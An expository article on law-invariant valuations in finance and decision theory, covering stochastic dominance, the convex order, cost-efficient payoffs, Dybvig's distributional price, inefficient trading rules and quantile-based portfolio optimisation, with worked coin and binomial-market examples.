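# Law invariance: valuing random payoffs by their distribution alone, and its role in portfolio choice

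## What it means for a value to depend only on the distribution

In mathematical finance, decision theory and insurance, a rule for valuing uncertain sums of money is law-invariant if it gives the same value to any two sums with the same probability distribution. ("Law" is an older word for distribution.) For example, one ticket might pay 1 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while another pays 1 on tails and nothing on heads. Each pays 1 with probability one half, so a law-invariant rule must value them equally, even though they never pay together. Most of the rules that economists and bank regulators use have this property. It makes many portfolio problems solvable, but law-invariant rules ignore the circumstances in which people receive money, which people often care about.

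Some vocabulary makes the definition exact. A state is a complete description of how the world turns out; the coin has two. A payoff X is a random amount of money at a fixed future date, with gains positive, and mathematically it is a function that assigns an amount X(ω) to every state ω. A reference probability P attaches probabilities to events, which are sets of states. The distribution of X under P is the list of possible amounts with their probabilities, and the cumulative distribution function F(x) = P(X ≤ x) records it in full. So does the inverse of F, the quantile function F⁻¹(p), which gives the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) is at least p. For either coin ticket, F⁻¹(p) is 0 for p up to one half and 1 above that. A functional V is a rule that assigns one number to each payoff, and it is law-invariant with respect to P if

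V(X) = V(Y) whenever X and Y have the same distribution under P.

The words "with respect to P" matter because if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the two tickets have different distributions and the definition no longer requires them to have the same value. Some authors define V on payoffs and others define it directly on distributions. Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, point out that the two versions are equivalent only once P is fixed. *Cost-efficient Payoffs under Model Ambiguity* (2022) uses the term "P-law invariant" and gives each candidate probability its own preference.

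With finitely many equally likely states, two payoffs have the same distribution exactly when one rearranges the other's amounts across the states. In *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, Pichler and Shapiro (2012) use the continuous counterpart of a rearrangement, a transformation of the state space that leaves the probability of every event unchanged. Applying such a transformation to a payoff does not change the value that a law-invariant functional assigns to it.

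### Valuations that qualify, and some that do not

The standard valuations are all law-invariant, because each formula below depends on X only through F. The last column gives the value of either coin ticket.

| Valuation | Formula | Either coin ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | E[u(X)], the average of u(x) over the distribution | ½u(0) + ½u(1) |
| Mean-variance | E[X] − c·Var(X), with c > 0 | ½ − ¼c |
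| Value at risk (VaR), 97.5% | the 97.5% quantile of the loss −X | 0 |
| Expected shortfall (ES), 97.5% | the average of the loss quantiles from 97.5% to 100% | 0 |
| Yaari's dual theory | ∫ w(1 − F(x)) dx over x ≥ 0, for payoffs that are never negative | w(½) |
| Rank-dependent utility | the same integral, with the distribution of u(X) in place of that of X | w(½)u(1), if u(0) = 0 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | a rank-dependent value for gains plus one for losses, around a fixed reference point | w(½)u(1), if the reference point is 0 |

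VaR and ES measure risk, so larger values are worse. International banking rules use ES at the 97.5% level for market risk, as Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024) note in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures*. The last three rows come from attempts to describe how people actually choose. In Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory, the investor values money in proportion to its amount but distorts probabilities through an increasing function w, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Rank-dependent utility adds a utility function u. Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, also separates gains from losses and allows a different distortion for each. It is law-invariant only if the reference point for gains and losses is a fixed sum, so an investor who measures them against the earnings of a neighbour's portfolio does not have law-invariant preferences.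 Bernard (2015), in *Cost-efficiency and Applications*, adds two more law-invariant objectives: the probability of exceeding a target K, P(X > K), and the Sharpe ratio, which divides the expected gain over a riskless investment by the standard deviation.

Market prices are not law-invariant under P. The pricing kernel ξ is the price today of one unit of money in a state, divided by the probability of that state, and a payoff X costs E[ξX]. Suppose that a unit on heads costs 0.40 today and a unit on tails costs 0.60. Then ξ is 0.8 on heads and 1.2 on tails, and the two tickets cost different amounts even though their payoffs have the same distribution. The prices 0.40 and 0.60 can also be treated as probabilities. Under this second probability, usually written Q, the price of a payoff is its expectation (interest is zero here), so prices are law-invariant with respect to Q. *Disappointment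 concordance and duet expectiles* (2024) concludes that, in a complete market, where every payoff has a unique price, two assets are certain to be equally good for an expected-utility investor if they have the same distribution under P and the same distribution under Q. The distribution under P determines the utility, and the distribution under Q determines the cost.

Covariance with the market fails for a similar reason. If the market rises by 10% on heads and falls by 10% on tails, the heads ticket has covariance +0.05 with the market return and the tails ticket has covariance −0.05. State-dependent utility, E[u(X, ω)], also fails, because it is designed to let the value of money depend on the state. If the investor loses a job on tails, and a unit of money then counts double, the tails ticket is worth twice as much as the heads ticket.

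When V applies to total wealth, law invariance rules out only a preference between two totals with the same distribution. An investor can still prefer one of two identically distributed tickets because of what they already own. If they hold a heads ticket, a second heads ticket brings the total to 2 or 0, while a tails ticket makes it 1 for certain. These totals have different distributions, so law invariance allows the investor to prefer the tails ticket, and a risk-averse investor will. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023) build an account of insurance on this observation in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*. What law invariance rules out depends on whether V applies to everything a person owns or to one investment account. Portfolio theory usually applies it to the account.

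### The link with stochastic dominance

A payoff Y first-order dominates X if, for every amount x, Y is at least as likely as X to pay more than x. This condition is weaker than paying more in every state. Suppose X is the heads ticket, which pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails, and Z pays nothing on heads and 1.5 on tails. The principle that more money is better in each state cannot rank them, because X pays more on heads and Z pays more on tails. But Z dominates X, because Z pays 1.5 with the same probability that X pays 1.

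Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel (2013), in *Rationalizing Investors Choice*, prove that a preference V is increasing and law-invariant if and only if it respects first-order stochastic dominance. "Increasing" here means that V(X) ≤ V(Y) whenever Y pays at least as much as X with probability one.

To prove this, suppose that V is increasing and law-invariant and that Y dominates X. Then the quantile function of Y lies on or above that of X at every level p. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and consider the payoffs F_X⁻¹(U) and F_Y⁻¹(U). They have the distributions of X and Y, but because both use the same U, the second is at least as large as the first in every state. Law invariance gives V(X) = V(F_X⁻¹(U)), monotonicity gives V(F_X⁻¹(U)) ≤ V(F_Y⁻¹(U)), and law invariance gives V(F_Y⁻¹(U)) = V(Y), so V(X) ≤ V(Y). In the coin example, this construction moves the 1.5 from tails to heads, which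 makes Z at least as large as X on both heads and tails. Conversely, suppose that V respects dominance. Two payoffs with the same distribution dominate each other, so V must value them equally. A payoff that is at least as large as another in every state dominates it, so V must be increasing.

Law invariance does not imply dominance. Mean-variance preferences with c = 1 assign 2 − 4 = −2 to a free ticket that pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails, and 0 to having no ticket. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 is also law-invariant, but it violates dominance because it weights each probability separately. If the weight on 10% is more than half the weight on 20%, a 10% chance of 100 and a 10% chance of 99 can together be valued above a 20% chance of 100. The cumulative version of 1992 removed this defect.

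Bernard and colleagues report that many economists consider a violation of dominance enough reason to reject a theory of choice. By the theorem, anyone who always prefers more money but cares about the state in which it arrives as well as its distribution must violate dominance in at least some choices. These economists must therefore reject any theory that allows such preferences.

### Why the states must be finely divisible

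The proof relied on a uniformly distributed U, which does not exist on every probability space. A probability space is atomless if every event of positive probability contains an event of smaller but still positive probability. Maccheroni and colleagues note that a space is atomless exactly when some payoff on it has a continuous distribution, such as a normal one. On such a space, every distribution is the distribution of some payoff.

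Otherwise the theorem can fail, as Liebrich and Wang show with a two-state example. State 0 has probability 2/3 and state 1 has probability 1/3. Because these probabilities differ, a payoff's distribution determines how much it pays in each state. Two payoffs with the same distribution are therefore identical, so *every* functional is law-invariant, even V(X) = X(1), which ignores state 0. This V is also increasing, but it violates dominance, because a ticket that pays 1 only in state 0 dominates a ticket that pays 1 only in state 1, yet V gives the first the value 0 and the second the value 1.

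*A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (Bonalli, Bonnet-Weill and Pfeiffer, 2025) uses the mirror image of this example. A coherent risk measure is monotone and convex, scales with the position, and rises by one unit when the loss rises by one unit for certain. On an atomless space, a law-invariant coherent risk measure is never below the expected loss (the paper's theorem requires a mild continuity condition when losses are bounded). On the two-state space, the measure equal to the loss in the likelier state assigns 0 to a loss whose mean is 1/3. Kusuoka's theorem, which builds all law-invariant coherent risk measures out of expected shortfalls, usually assumes an atomless space for the same reason.

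The problem comes from the unequal probabilities, not from having finitely many states. With N equally likely states, payoffs can be rearranged across states without changing their distribution, and Maccheroni and colleagues allow such spaces alongside atomless ones. The example can be repaired by using a fair coin to split state 0 into two, which gives three states of probability 1/3 each. A payoff of 1 in the first state only then has the same distribution as a payoff of 1 in the last state only, but V(X) = X(1) assigns them values of 0 and 1, so V is no longer law-invariant. In an atomless space, states can be split this way indefinitely.

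### Spread and the convex order

First-order dominance cannot rank two payoffs that have the same mean but different distributions. The convex order ranks many such pairs by how spread out they are. X lies below Y in the convex order if E[φ(X)] ≤ E[φ(Y)] for every convex function φ for which the expectations exist. Taking φ(x) = x and φ(x) = −x shows that the means are equal, and φ(x) = x² then shows that Y has at least the variance of X. For example, a certain payment of ½ lies below the coin ticket. In 1970, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz proposed defining risk aversion as respect for this order, with the less spread-out payoff always at least as good. Rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory can both violate the convex order while respecting first-order dominance.

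The convex order is closely tied to law invariance. In the coin example, half a heads ticket plus half a tails ticket pays ½ for certain, so averaging these two payoffs, which have the same distribution, removes the spread. Bernard and Sturm (2026), in *Cost-efficiency in Incomplete Markets*, recall the general result that, on an atomless space, the payoffs below X in the convex order are exactly the averages of payoffs distributed like X, together with the limits of such averages.

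Suppose a law-invariant risk figure is also quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two positions is never riskier than the riskier of the two. Every payoff distributed like X has the same risk as X, so no average of these payoffs is riskier than X. If the figure is also lower semicontinuous (it cannot jump up in the limit), then no payoff below X in the convex order is riskier than X. Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues (2024) prove this for a very wide class of payoffs in *Law-invariant functionals on general spaces of random variables*. The converse is immediate, so law invariance and monotonicity in the convex order are equivalent for quasiconvex, lower semicontinuous risk figures.

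Without quasiconvexity, a law-invariant risk measure can rate a gamble as less risky than a certain loss with the same mean. VaR is not quasiconvex, and it does this for a certain loss of 2 and a 2% chance of losing 100. Both have a mean loss of 2, but VaR at 97.5% is 2 for the certain loss and 0 for the gamble. ES at the same level is 2 for the certain loss and 80 for the gamble.

Bernard and Sturm find that a weaker taste for mixing is enough. They call a preference diversification-loving if it never ranks a mixture of *identically distributed* payoffs below the payoffs themselves, and they show that, under a continuity condition, this is equivalent to respecting the convex order. Such a preference may still dislike mixtures of payoffs with different distributions, as their example V(X) = E[X] − Var(X)^¼ shows. A payoff of 5 or 7 with equal chances has a value of 5, and so does a payoff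 of 3 or 11. If the same coin toss makes both payoffs high or both low, their half-and-half mixture has a value of about 4.92.

### Reasons for the assumption

One principled argument for law invariance is that risk should not depend on "the particular probability space" on which an analyst represents a position (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026, *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*). Two banks that model the same loss distribution, one with a coin and the other with a random-number generator, should report the same risk figure. This argument is persuasive if the states serve only to generate the distribution, but states such as a market crash or a boom also have economic meaning.

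A stronger argument is practical. Shen and colleagues call law invariance the fundamental property that makes risk measures applicable, since it connects them to statistics. A law-invariant risk measure is a function of the distribution F, which an analyst can estimate from observations. *Unbiased estimation of risk* (2016) considers how to assess the risk of a future position from a sample of past values, and *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (2020) estimates risk by applying the function to the estimated distribution. To estimate ES at 97.5% from 1,000 recorded losses, an analyst averages the 25 largest. The analyst doesn't need to know what else was happening when those losses occurred, but would need that information to evaluate a state-dependent utility.

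All of this assumes that the probability measure P is reliable. Shen and colleagues note that before the 2008 crisis, models of mortgage defaults understated the losses on mortgage-backed securities, and many firms held too little capital as a result. Any such error in P carries over in full to a law-invariant value.

Then there is the gain in tractability. An investor with budget x₀ who maximises V(X) subject to E[ξX] = x₀ has to choose an amount for every state. If V is increasing and law-invariant, the best payoff must be the cheapest one with its distribution (cost-efficient, in the jargon), and it is enough to choose the distribution. When ξ has a continuous distribution, the unknown becomes a single increasing function q, the quantile function of final wealth, with the budget constraint

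∫₀¹ q(p) F_ξ⁻¹(1 − p) dp = x₀.

Bernard and Sturm trace this method to two papers that Philip Dybvig published in 1988. It is especially useful for behavioural theories such as cumulative prospect theory, whose objectives are often not concave in the payoff, so the usual optimisation methods fail. It also underlies the distribution builder, a tool in which savers choose how they would like their wealth to be distributed across one hundred scenarios and learn whether they can afford it, without having to specify a utility function.

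By the theorem, respecting dominance is equivalent to law invariance for anyone who prefers more money to less, so a person who doubts one should also doubt the other. Respect for dominance, which writers also cite in favour of law invariance, therefore cannot count as a separate reason for it.

Decision theorists call nearly the same property probabilistic sophistication, a term that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler introduced in 1992. The main difference is that finance usually takes P as given, while decision theory uses whatever probability would explain a person's choices, if there is one. Definitions also vary. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) requires only indifference between payoffs with the same distribution, while *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) and *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) also require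 respect for stochastic dominance. Under the stricter definition, mean-variance preferences are law-invariant but not probabilistically sophisticated.

Because P is not given in advance, the property has consequences that an observer can check. *New developments in revealed preference theory* describes one, due to Larry Epstein. If a person buys more money in state t than in state s although money in t costs more, the person must consider t strictly more likely. Otherwise, swapping the two amounts would produce a payoff at least as good in distribution at a lower cost. If the same person buys more money in s than in t at other prices, where money in s costs more, no single probability can explain both purchases.

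## A two-period market: the same distribution at two prices

A law-invariant investor choosing between the two coin tickets should buy the heads ticket, which costs 0.40, because the tails ticket has the same distribution and costs 0.60. The same comparison applies to much more complicated payoffs, and many financial products and trading rules cost more than is needed to get the same distribution.

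Bernard illustrates this with a stock that costs 16 today and either doubles or halves in each of two periods. The interest rate is zero, and a rise has probability 1/2 each time. The stock ends at 64 after two rises, at 16 after one rise and one fall, and at 4 after two falls. As with the coin tickets, the price of a payoff is its expectation under a second probability, called risk-neutral. Under this probability, the stock's expected price next period equals its price today. If q is the risk-neutral probability of a rise, then 32q + 8(1 − q) = 16, so q = 1/3. Dividing a state's risk-neutral probability by its real probability gives the kernel ξ.

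| Final stock price | Real probability | Risk-neutral probability | Kernel ξ | X | Y | Y plus the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 1 | 3 | 3⅔ |
| 16 | 1/2 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 2 | 2 | 2⅔ |
| 4 | 1/4 | 4/9 | 16/9 | 3 | 1 | 1⅔ |
| Price today | | | | 21/9 | 15/9 | 21/9 |

X and Y both pay 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so every law-invariant functional gives them the same value. But X costs 1/9 + 8/9 + 12/9 = 21/9, while Y costs 3/9 + 8/9 + 4/9 = 15/9. An investor with 21/9 to spend can buy Y and keep the remaining 2/3 in the bank, which adds 2/3 to every outcome. This payoff first-order dominates X, although it pays less than X when the stock ends at 4 (1⅔ instead of 3). An investor with law-invariant preferences would therefore never buy X, though it might be a sensible choice for someone who needs money most after a collapse in the stock.

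The two payoffs differ in price because they require opposite trades in the stock. To produce Y, the investor holds 2/3 in the stock during each period and the rest in the bank. To produce X, the investor sells short (borrows and sells) stock worth 2/3 in each period. The stock's expected return is 25% per period, so Y's position gains 1/6 per period on average and X's loses 1/6. Both payoffs have a mean of 2, so over two periods Y costs 2 − 1/3 = 5/3 and X costs 2 + 1/3 = 7/3.

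### The cheapest payoff with a given distribution

If two states have the same probability p and X pays less in the one with the lower kernel, swapping the two amounts lowers the price without changing the distribution. The price falls by p times the difference in the kernel times the difference in the amounts. In the example, swapping the amounts at 64 and 4 saves 1/4 × 12/9 × 2 = 2/3. With finitely many equally likely states, an investor can repeat such swaps until the larger amounts are in the states with the lower kernel, which gives the lowest price of any rearrangement.

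Dybvig (1988), in *Distributional Analysis of Portfolio Choice*, built a theory of prices on this idea, now called the payoff distribution pricing model. Central to it is the distributional price, the lowest price at which an investor can buy a given distribution. For payoffs of 1, 2 or 3 with the probabilities above, this price is 15/9, so Y is cost-efficient and an investor who buys X overpays by 2/3.

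For general distributions, the Hardy–Littlewood inequalities take the place of the swaps. If X has distribution F, then

∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) F_ξ⁻¹(1 − p) dp ≤ E[ξX] ≤ ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) F_ξ⁻¹(p) dp.

The integral on the left pairs the largest amounts with the smallest values of the kernel, and the integral on the right pairs large with large. To see why these are the extremes, suppose that X is never negative and write its price as

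E[ξX] = ∫∫ P(ξ > s and X > x) ds dx.

The distributions of ξ and X determine P(ξ > s) and P(X > x), so a rearrangement can only change how much the two events overlap. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, two events with probabilities a and b overlap with probability between max(a + b − 1, 0) and min(a, b). If X decreases as ξ increases, the event X > x occurs in the states where ξ is lowest, and the event ξ > s occurs in those where ξ is highest. The overlap is then as small as possible for every s and x at once, so the price is also as small as possible.

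If ξ has a continuous distribution, there is an explicit formula for the cheapest payoff:

X* = F⁻¹(1 − F_ξ(ξ)).

F_ξ(ξ) is the rank of a state by its kernel, from 0 for the cheapest to 1 for the most expensive, and is uniformly distributed. Because 1 − F_ξ(ξ) is also uniform, X* has distribution F. In a state that is more expensive than 90% of the others, X* pays the 10% quantile of F. X* attains the lower bound because it decreases in ξ. The most expensive payoff with the same distribution is F⁻¹(F_ξ(ξ)).

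Bernard and Sturm show that X* is the unique cheapest payoff with distribution F, up to differences of probability zero. If another payoff attains the lower bound, its overlap with ξ must be minimal for almost every s and x, so it has the same joint distribution with ξ as X* has. Since ξ determines X*, it must determine the other payoff by the same formula. Uniqueness can fail when the kernel has ties. In the two-period market, the kernel has the same value after a rise then a fall as after a fall then a rise, so paying 1.5 after one sequence and 2.5 after the other costs the same if the two amounts are swapped.

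Suppose that an investor has a law-invariant V and that adding a sure sum of money to a payoff always raises V. Then any payoff X that maximises V for a given budget must be cost-efficient. Otherwise the investor could buy the cheaper payoff X*, which has the same distribution, and bank the money saved. Law invariance gives V(X*) = V(X), and the banked money raises the value above V(X), so X would not maximise V. The proof does not require V to be concave or to respect dominance, so it covers cumulative prospect theory and also mean-variance preferences, under which a sure gain raises the value by its full amount.

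### Payoffs that depend on the path of the stock price

The Black–Scholes model is the standard continuous-time counterpart of the two-period market. The stock has a constant expected growth rate μ and a constant volatility σ, and the bank pays a constant rate r. If S₀ is the stock price today and S_T the price at the final date, the kernel is

ξ = α(S_T/S₀)^(−β), with β = (μ − r)/σ²,

where α is a constant. When μ exceeds r, the kernel falls as the final stock price rises. The cheapest payoff with distribution F is then F⁻¹(F_S(S_T)), where F_S is the distribution of S_T. This is an increasing function of the final stock price, and the path by which the stock reached that price has no effect on it. If μ equals r, the kernel is constant, all payoffs with the same distribution cost the same, and there is nothing to save.

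Bernard, Moraux and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences*, prove that, for any investor with increasing law-invariant preferences, every payoff that is not increasing in S_T has a strictly better alternative at the same price. The investor can buy the cheapest payoff with the same distribution and put the saving in the bank.

They also show that an investor with law-invariant preferences never needs a path-dependent payoff, even if the investor does not always prefer more money. For any payoff, there is a path-independent one with the same distribution and the same price. One construction uses the rank of the final stock price, U = F_S(S_T), and a level a between 0 and 1. It pays F⁻¹(U) if U is above a and F⁻¹(a − U) otherwise. This reverses the order of payments in the states where U is below a and leaves the distribution unchanged. The result is the cheapest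 payoff with distribution F when a = 0 and the most expensive when a = 1. The price varies continuously with a, so some a gives the price of the original payoff.

Asian options are a common path-dependent product. An Asian call pays the amount by which the average stock price over a period exceeds a fixed strike price. Bernard prices a one-year version that uses the geometric average of the stock price on a set of dates, with the initial stock price and the strike both at 100, μ = 9%, r = 5% and σ = 20%. The option costs 5.5, the cheapest payoff with the same distribution costs 5.3, and the most expensive costs 8.4.

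If the averaging is continuous, the cheapest payoff is a multiple of a call option on S_T^(1/√3). The exponent is 1/√3 because the logarithm of the average price has one third of the variance of the logarithm of the final price, and raising S_T to this power reduces the variance of its logarithm by the same factor. The saving is small because the average price tends to be high when the final price is high (their logarithms have a correlation of about 0.87). A put option, which pays most when the stock ends lowest, is much further from cost-efficient.

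Path-independence relies on the kernel being a function of the final stock price. If μ or σ varies over time, the kernel can depend on the path, and then so can the cheapest payoff. That payoff must still decrease in the kernel, but it need not increase in the stock price. Kernels estimated from option prices do not always fall as the market rises. The result also assumes the investor needs the money only at the final date.

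### How much common trading rules waste

A rule for buying and selling a stock also produces a payoff at the final date, so the same test applies to it. Dybvig (1988), in *Inefficient Dynamic Portfolio Strategies or How to Throw Away a Million Dollars*, used the test to measure the cost of rules that investors follow. He found that several are dominated because they are not fully diversified over time.

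A stop-loss rule illustrates this in a four-period version of the market above. An investor puts 16 into the stock and sells everything if the price ever falls to 8. If the stock falls once and then rises three times, it ends at 64, but the investor sold after the first period and has only 8. If it rises twice and then falls twice, the investor still holds the stock and has 16. Both paths have a real probability of 1/16, but their risk-neutral probabilities are 2/81 for the first and 4/81 for the second, so the investor has the larger amount on the more expensive path. Swapping the two amounts saves 8 × 2/81, or about 0.20, which is 1.2% of the initial investment. The waste arises because final wealth depends too much on the early returns and, after a sale, not at all on the later ones.

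Jouini and Kallal, in *Efficient Trading Strategies in the Presence of Market Frictions*, report that Dybvig's estimates were of the order of 0.5% a year for stop-loss rules, lock-in rules (which sell once a gain reaches a target) and portfolio insurance that the investor renews repeatedly over a longer horizon. Their own calculation for a stop-loss rule gives 0.79% over one year. It assumes that the investor borrows at 8% to buy a stock with an expected return of 18% and a volatility of 20%, and sells after an unexpected loss of 10%.

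An investor can put a floor under final wealth without wasting money. Gollier (1997) shows that the stop-loss rule is inefficient for risk-averse investors, but a slight modification, which keeps a minimum reserve and invests the rest in equity, is efficient. In the four-period market, an investor could leave 8 in the bank and put 8 into the stock. Final wealth is then 8 plus half the final stock price, so it never falls below 8 and always rises with the stock.

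The same reasoning applies to dollar cost averaging, which means investing a sum in equal instalments instead of all at once. Earlier researchers had tried to explain its popularity by assuming that investors have more complicated attitudes to risk. Hayley (2010), in *Dollar Cost Averaging*, shows that such explanations cannot work, because another strategy produces the same distribution of final wealth with less capital. He attributes the popularity to a mistaken comparison between the average cost per share and the average price. The average cost is lower because equal instalments buy more shares when the price is low. But an investor could match the average price while spending the same total only by buying an equal number of shares each time, and choosing that number requires knowing future prices. Hayley's argument does not rule out other possible benefits, such as stopping investors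 from trying to time the market.

Dybvig also proposed the distributional price as a measure of a fund manager's performance. Suppose that 100 invested in a fund produces a distribution of final wealth with a distributional price of 103. The manager has then turned 100 into a distribution that would cost 103 in the market. If the distributional price is 97, the investor could have bought the same distribution for 97 without the manager. The usual measure, based on the capital asset pricing model, compares a fund's average return with its exposure to the market. It can misjudge a manager who trades on private information, because such a manager's returns are typically not normally distributed, even if the returns of the underlying securities are. Dybvig's measure remains valid in that case.

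*Hedge fund performance 1990-2000* applied a continuous-time version of the measure to monthly returns from 77 hedge funds and 13 hedge fund indices. It found 72 of the funds and 12 of the indices inefficient, with average losses of 6.42% a year for single funds and 2.76% for indices. These figures assume that each fund is the investor's only investment. It also found that part of the loss on single funds disappears when an investor combines them.

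All of these estimates depend on the assumption that the investor holds nothing else. Suppose someone in the two-period market also has a job that pays 4 if the stock ends at 64, 2 if it ends at 16 and nothing if it ends at 4. Buying X brings their total wealth to 5, 4 and 3. The total rises as the kernel falls, so it is cost-efficient, even though X on its own is not. Jouini and Kallal note that in a complete market without frictions, some other income can rationalise any trading strategy in this way. An estimated loss of 0.5% a year is therefore real for an investor who judges the account by itself, but someone who uses the account to offset other risks may lose nothing.

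### Why one choice of wealth cannot separate the theories

Every increasing law-invariant investor chooses a cost-efficient payoff. Bernard also gives a converse, the rationalisation theorem: if a cost-efficient payoff has a continuous, increasing distribution F, some investor who maximises expected utility with a concave utility function would choose it. The utility function is

U(x) = ∫ F_ξ⁻¹(1 − F(y)) dy, with y running from a constant to x.

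Its slope at x is F_ξ⁻¹(1 − F(x)), which is positive and falls as x rises, so this investor prefers more money and is risk-averse. At the payoff X* = F⁻¹(1 − F_ξ(ξ)), the slope equals ξ in every state. Because U is concave, it lies below its tangent line, so any other payoff X satisfies

U(X) ≤ U(X*) + ξ(X − X*).

When we take expectations, the last term becomes the difference in price between X and X*. If both cost the whole budget, this difference is zero, so E[U(X)] is at most E[U(X*)]. For distributions with jumps, a similar result holds with a concave utility function that may have kinks.

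A utility function that rationalises Y in the two-period market must have a slope proportional to 16/9 at 1, 8/9 at 2 and 4/9 at 3. This slope halves with each extra unit of money, as it does for U(x) = −2^(−x). An investor with this utility function and a budget of 15/9 would buy Y. In the Black–Scholes market of the Asian option, β is 1, so the kernel is proportional to 1/S_T. An investor who puts everything into the stock and holds it makes the same choice as one who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth.

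We therefore cannot tell from one observed choice of final wealth which theory an investor follows. For example, if the best payoff for an investor who follows cumulative prospect theory has a continuous distribution, some risk-averse expected-utility investor would choose the same payoff in the same market. This holds even though people may take risks to avoid a loss under prospect theory, which a risk-averse expected-utility investor would not do. We can infer from the payoff that the investor bought its distribution at the lowest price, but little else about how they chose it.

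The utility function in the theorem depends on the kernel and on the chosen distribution, so it may not predict the same person's next choice. That choice can test it. Someone with utility −2^(−x) who has one more unit to spend should move from payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 to payoffs of 4, 3 and 2. If they choose something else, this utility function is wrong, although another concave one may still fit both choices. Telling the theories apart requires several portfolio choices at different budgets or prices, or direct choices between lotteries.

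### Incomplete markets and trading costs

The markets so far have been complete. In an incomplete market, trading cannot reproduce some payoffs exactly, and many kernels are consistent with the prices of the traded assets. Bernard and Sturm therefore define the cost of a payoff as its superhedging price, the smallest sum from which trading can produce at least that payoff in every state. This price equals the largest value of E[ξX] over all these kernels.

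If a cheaper payoff with the same distribution is available, a law-invariant investor should still buy it and keep the difference. But the cheapest payoff with a given distribution may now be one that no risk-averse investor wants.

Jouini and Kallal show this with an example in which buying and selling prices differ, and the coin tickets fit it. Suppose the heads ticket costs 0.60 to buy and sells for 0.40. An investor can create a tails ticket by selling a heads ticket and putting 1 in the bank, which also costs 0.60. Either ticket is then the cheapest way to obtain its distribution. But a sure payment of ½, which lies below both tickets in the convex order, costs only 0.50, so a risk-averse investor would buy neither ticket.

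Bernard and Sturm's solution is to call a payoff perfectly cost-efficient if no cheaper payoff has the same distribution or lies below it in the convex order. The coin tickets fail this test. Under a continuity condition, any payoff that is optimal for an investor with increasing, diversification-loving preferences passes it. The rationalisation theorem also still holds. Under further conditions on the distributions, the perfectly cost-efficient payoffs are exactly those that some concave expected-utility investor would choose, and each has the form F⁻¹(1 − F_ξ(ξ)) for one of the possible kernels.

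These results are weaker than those for complete markets in two respects. First, the relevant kernel depends on the distribution the investor wants, so investors may disagree about which states are expensive. Second, the preferences must be diversification-loving, which excludes some versions of cumulative prospect theory, whereas in complete markets law invariance and a preference for more money were enough. The distribution builder also has a practical problem, because a saver might ask for a distribution that no risk-averse investor should choose.

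Jouini and Kallal extend the analysis to proportional trading costs, short-selling costs and borrowing costs, but not to fixed charges per trade. Such frictions can make an otherwise efficient strategy wasteful. Without trading costs, a call option on the stock is cost-efficient in the Black–Scholes model because it pays more when the stock ends higher. An investor can reproduce the option by continually adjusting a holding of the stock. But if each trade costs 0.1% of its value, trading more often raises the total cost until the strategy costs at least as much as buying the stock outright. For a one-year call with a strike at today's stock price, Jouini and Kallal find that the waste is at least 84% of the stock's value. This figure assumes ever more frequent trading, which no sensible investor would do at that cost.

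Frictions can also make a wasteful strategy efficient. The stop-loss rule with borrowed money wasted 0.79% a year when the investor could borrow at the lending rate. If the borrowing rate is three percentage points above the lending rate, the waste falls to 0.49%. At ten points it disappears, because the extra interest cancels the stock's expected gain over the interest rate. Money is then equally expensive for this investor in every state, so it doesn't matter on which paths the larger amounts arrive.

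This is a weak defence of the rule. When money is equally expensive in every state, a strictly risk-averse investor would not borrow to buy the stock, and only someone indifferent to the risk would follow the strategy. Jouini and Kallal also report that individuals typically paid about 2.5 percentage points above the lending rate to borrow against their shares, and about ten points on credit card debt. So an investor who borrowed against shares would still have wasted money by using the stop-loss rule.

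## An investor with a savings target, and one who distorts probabilities

An investor with law-invariant preferences who knows which distribution of wealth they want only has to buy the cheapest payoff with that distribution. Most investors know only their objective, such as reaching a savings target, and still have to find the best distribution they can afford. The quantile formulation finds it in four steps, with the quantile function of final wealth, G, as the unknown.

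1. Write the objective in terms of G. Expected utility E[u(X)] becomes ∫₀¹ u(G(p)) dp, and the probability of reaching a target b becomes the share of levels p at which G(p) is at least b. Every law-invariant V has such a form, because G determines the distribution.
2. Replace the budget constraint E[ξX] = x₀ with ∫₀¹ G(p) F_ξ⁻¹(1 − p) dp = x₀. The integral is the price of the cheapest payoff with quantile function G.
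3. Find the increasing function G that maximises the objective within this budget.
4. Buy the payoff X = G(1 − F_ξ(ξ)).

Xu (2013), in *A New Characterization of Comonotonicity and its Application in Behavioral Finance*, proves that this procedure finds the optimal payoffs for any increasing law-invariant objective. The procedure can also handle extra constraints that concern only the distribution. A ban on negative wealth becomes G(p) ≥ 0, and a requirement to have at least b with probability α becomes G(1 − α) ≥ b. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Minimal Quantile Functions Subject to Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, require wealth to first-order dominate a benchmark, so G must lie on or above the benchmark's quantile function.

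For expected utility, step 3 is easy. At each level p, the investor chooses the amount G(p) that maximises u(G(p)) − λG(p)F_ξ⁻¹(1 − p), where the multiplier λ is the value of an extra unit of budget. If u is concave, the solution satisfies u′(G(p)) = λF_ξ⁻¹(1 − p). The right-hand side falls as p rises, so G rises, as a quantile function must. This solves the classical portfolio problem that Robert Merton posed in 1969, which other methods solve equally well.

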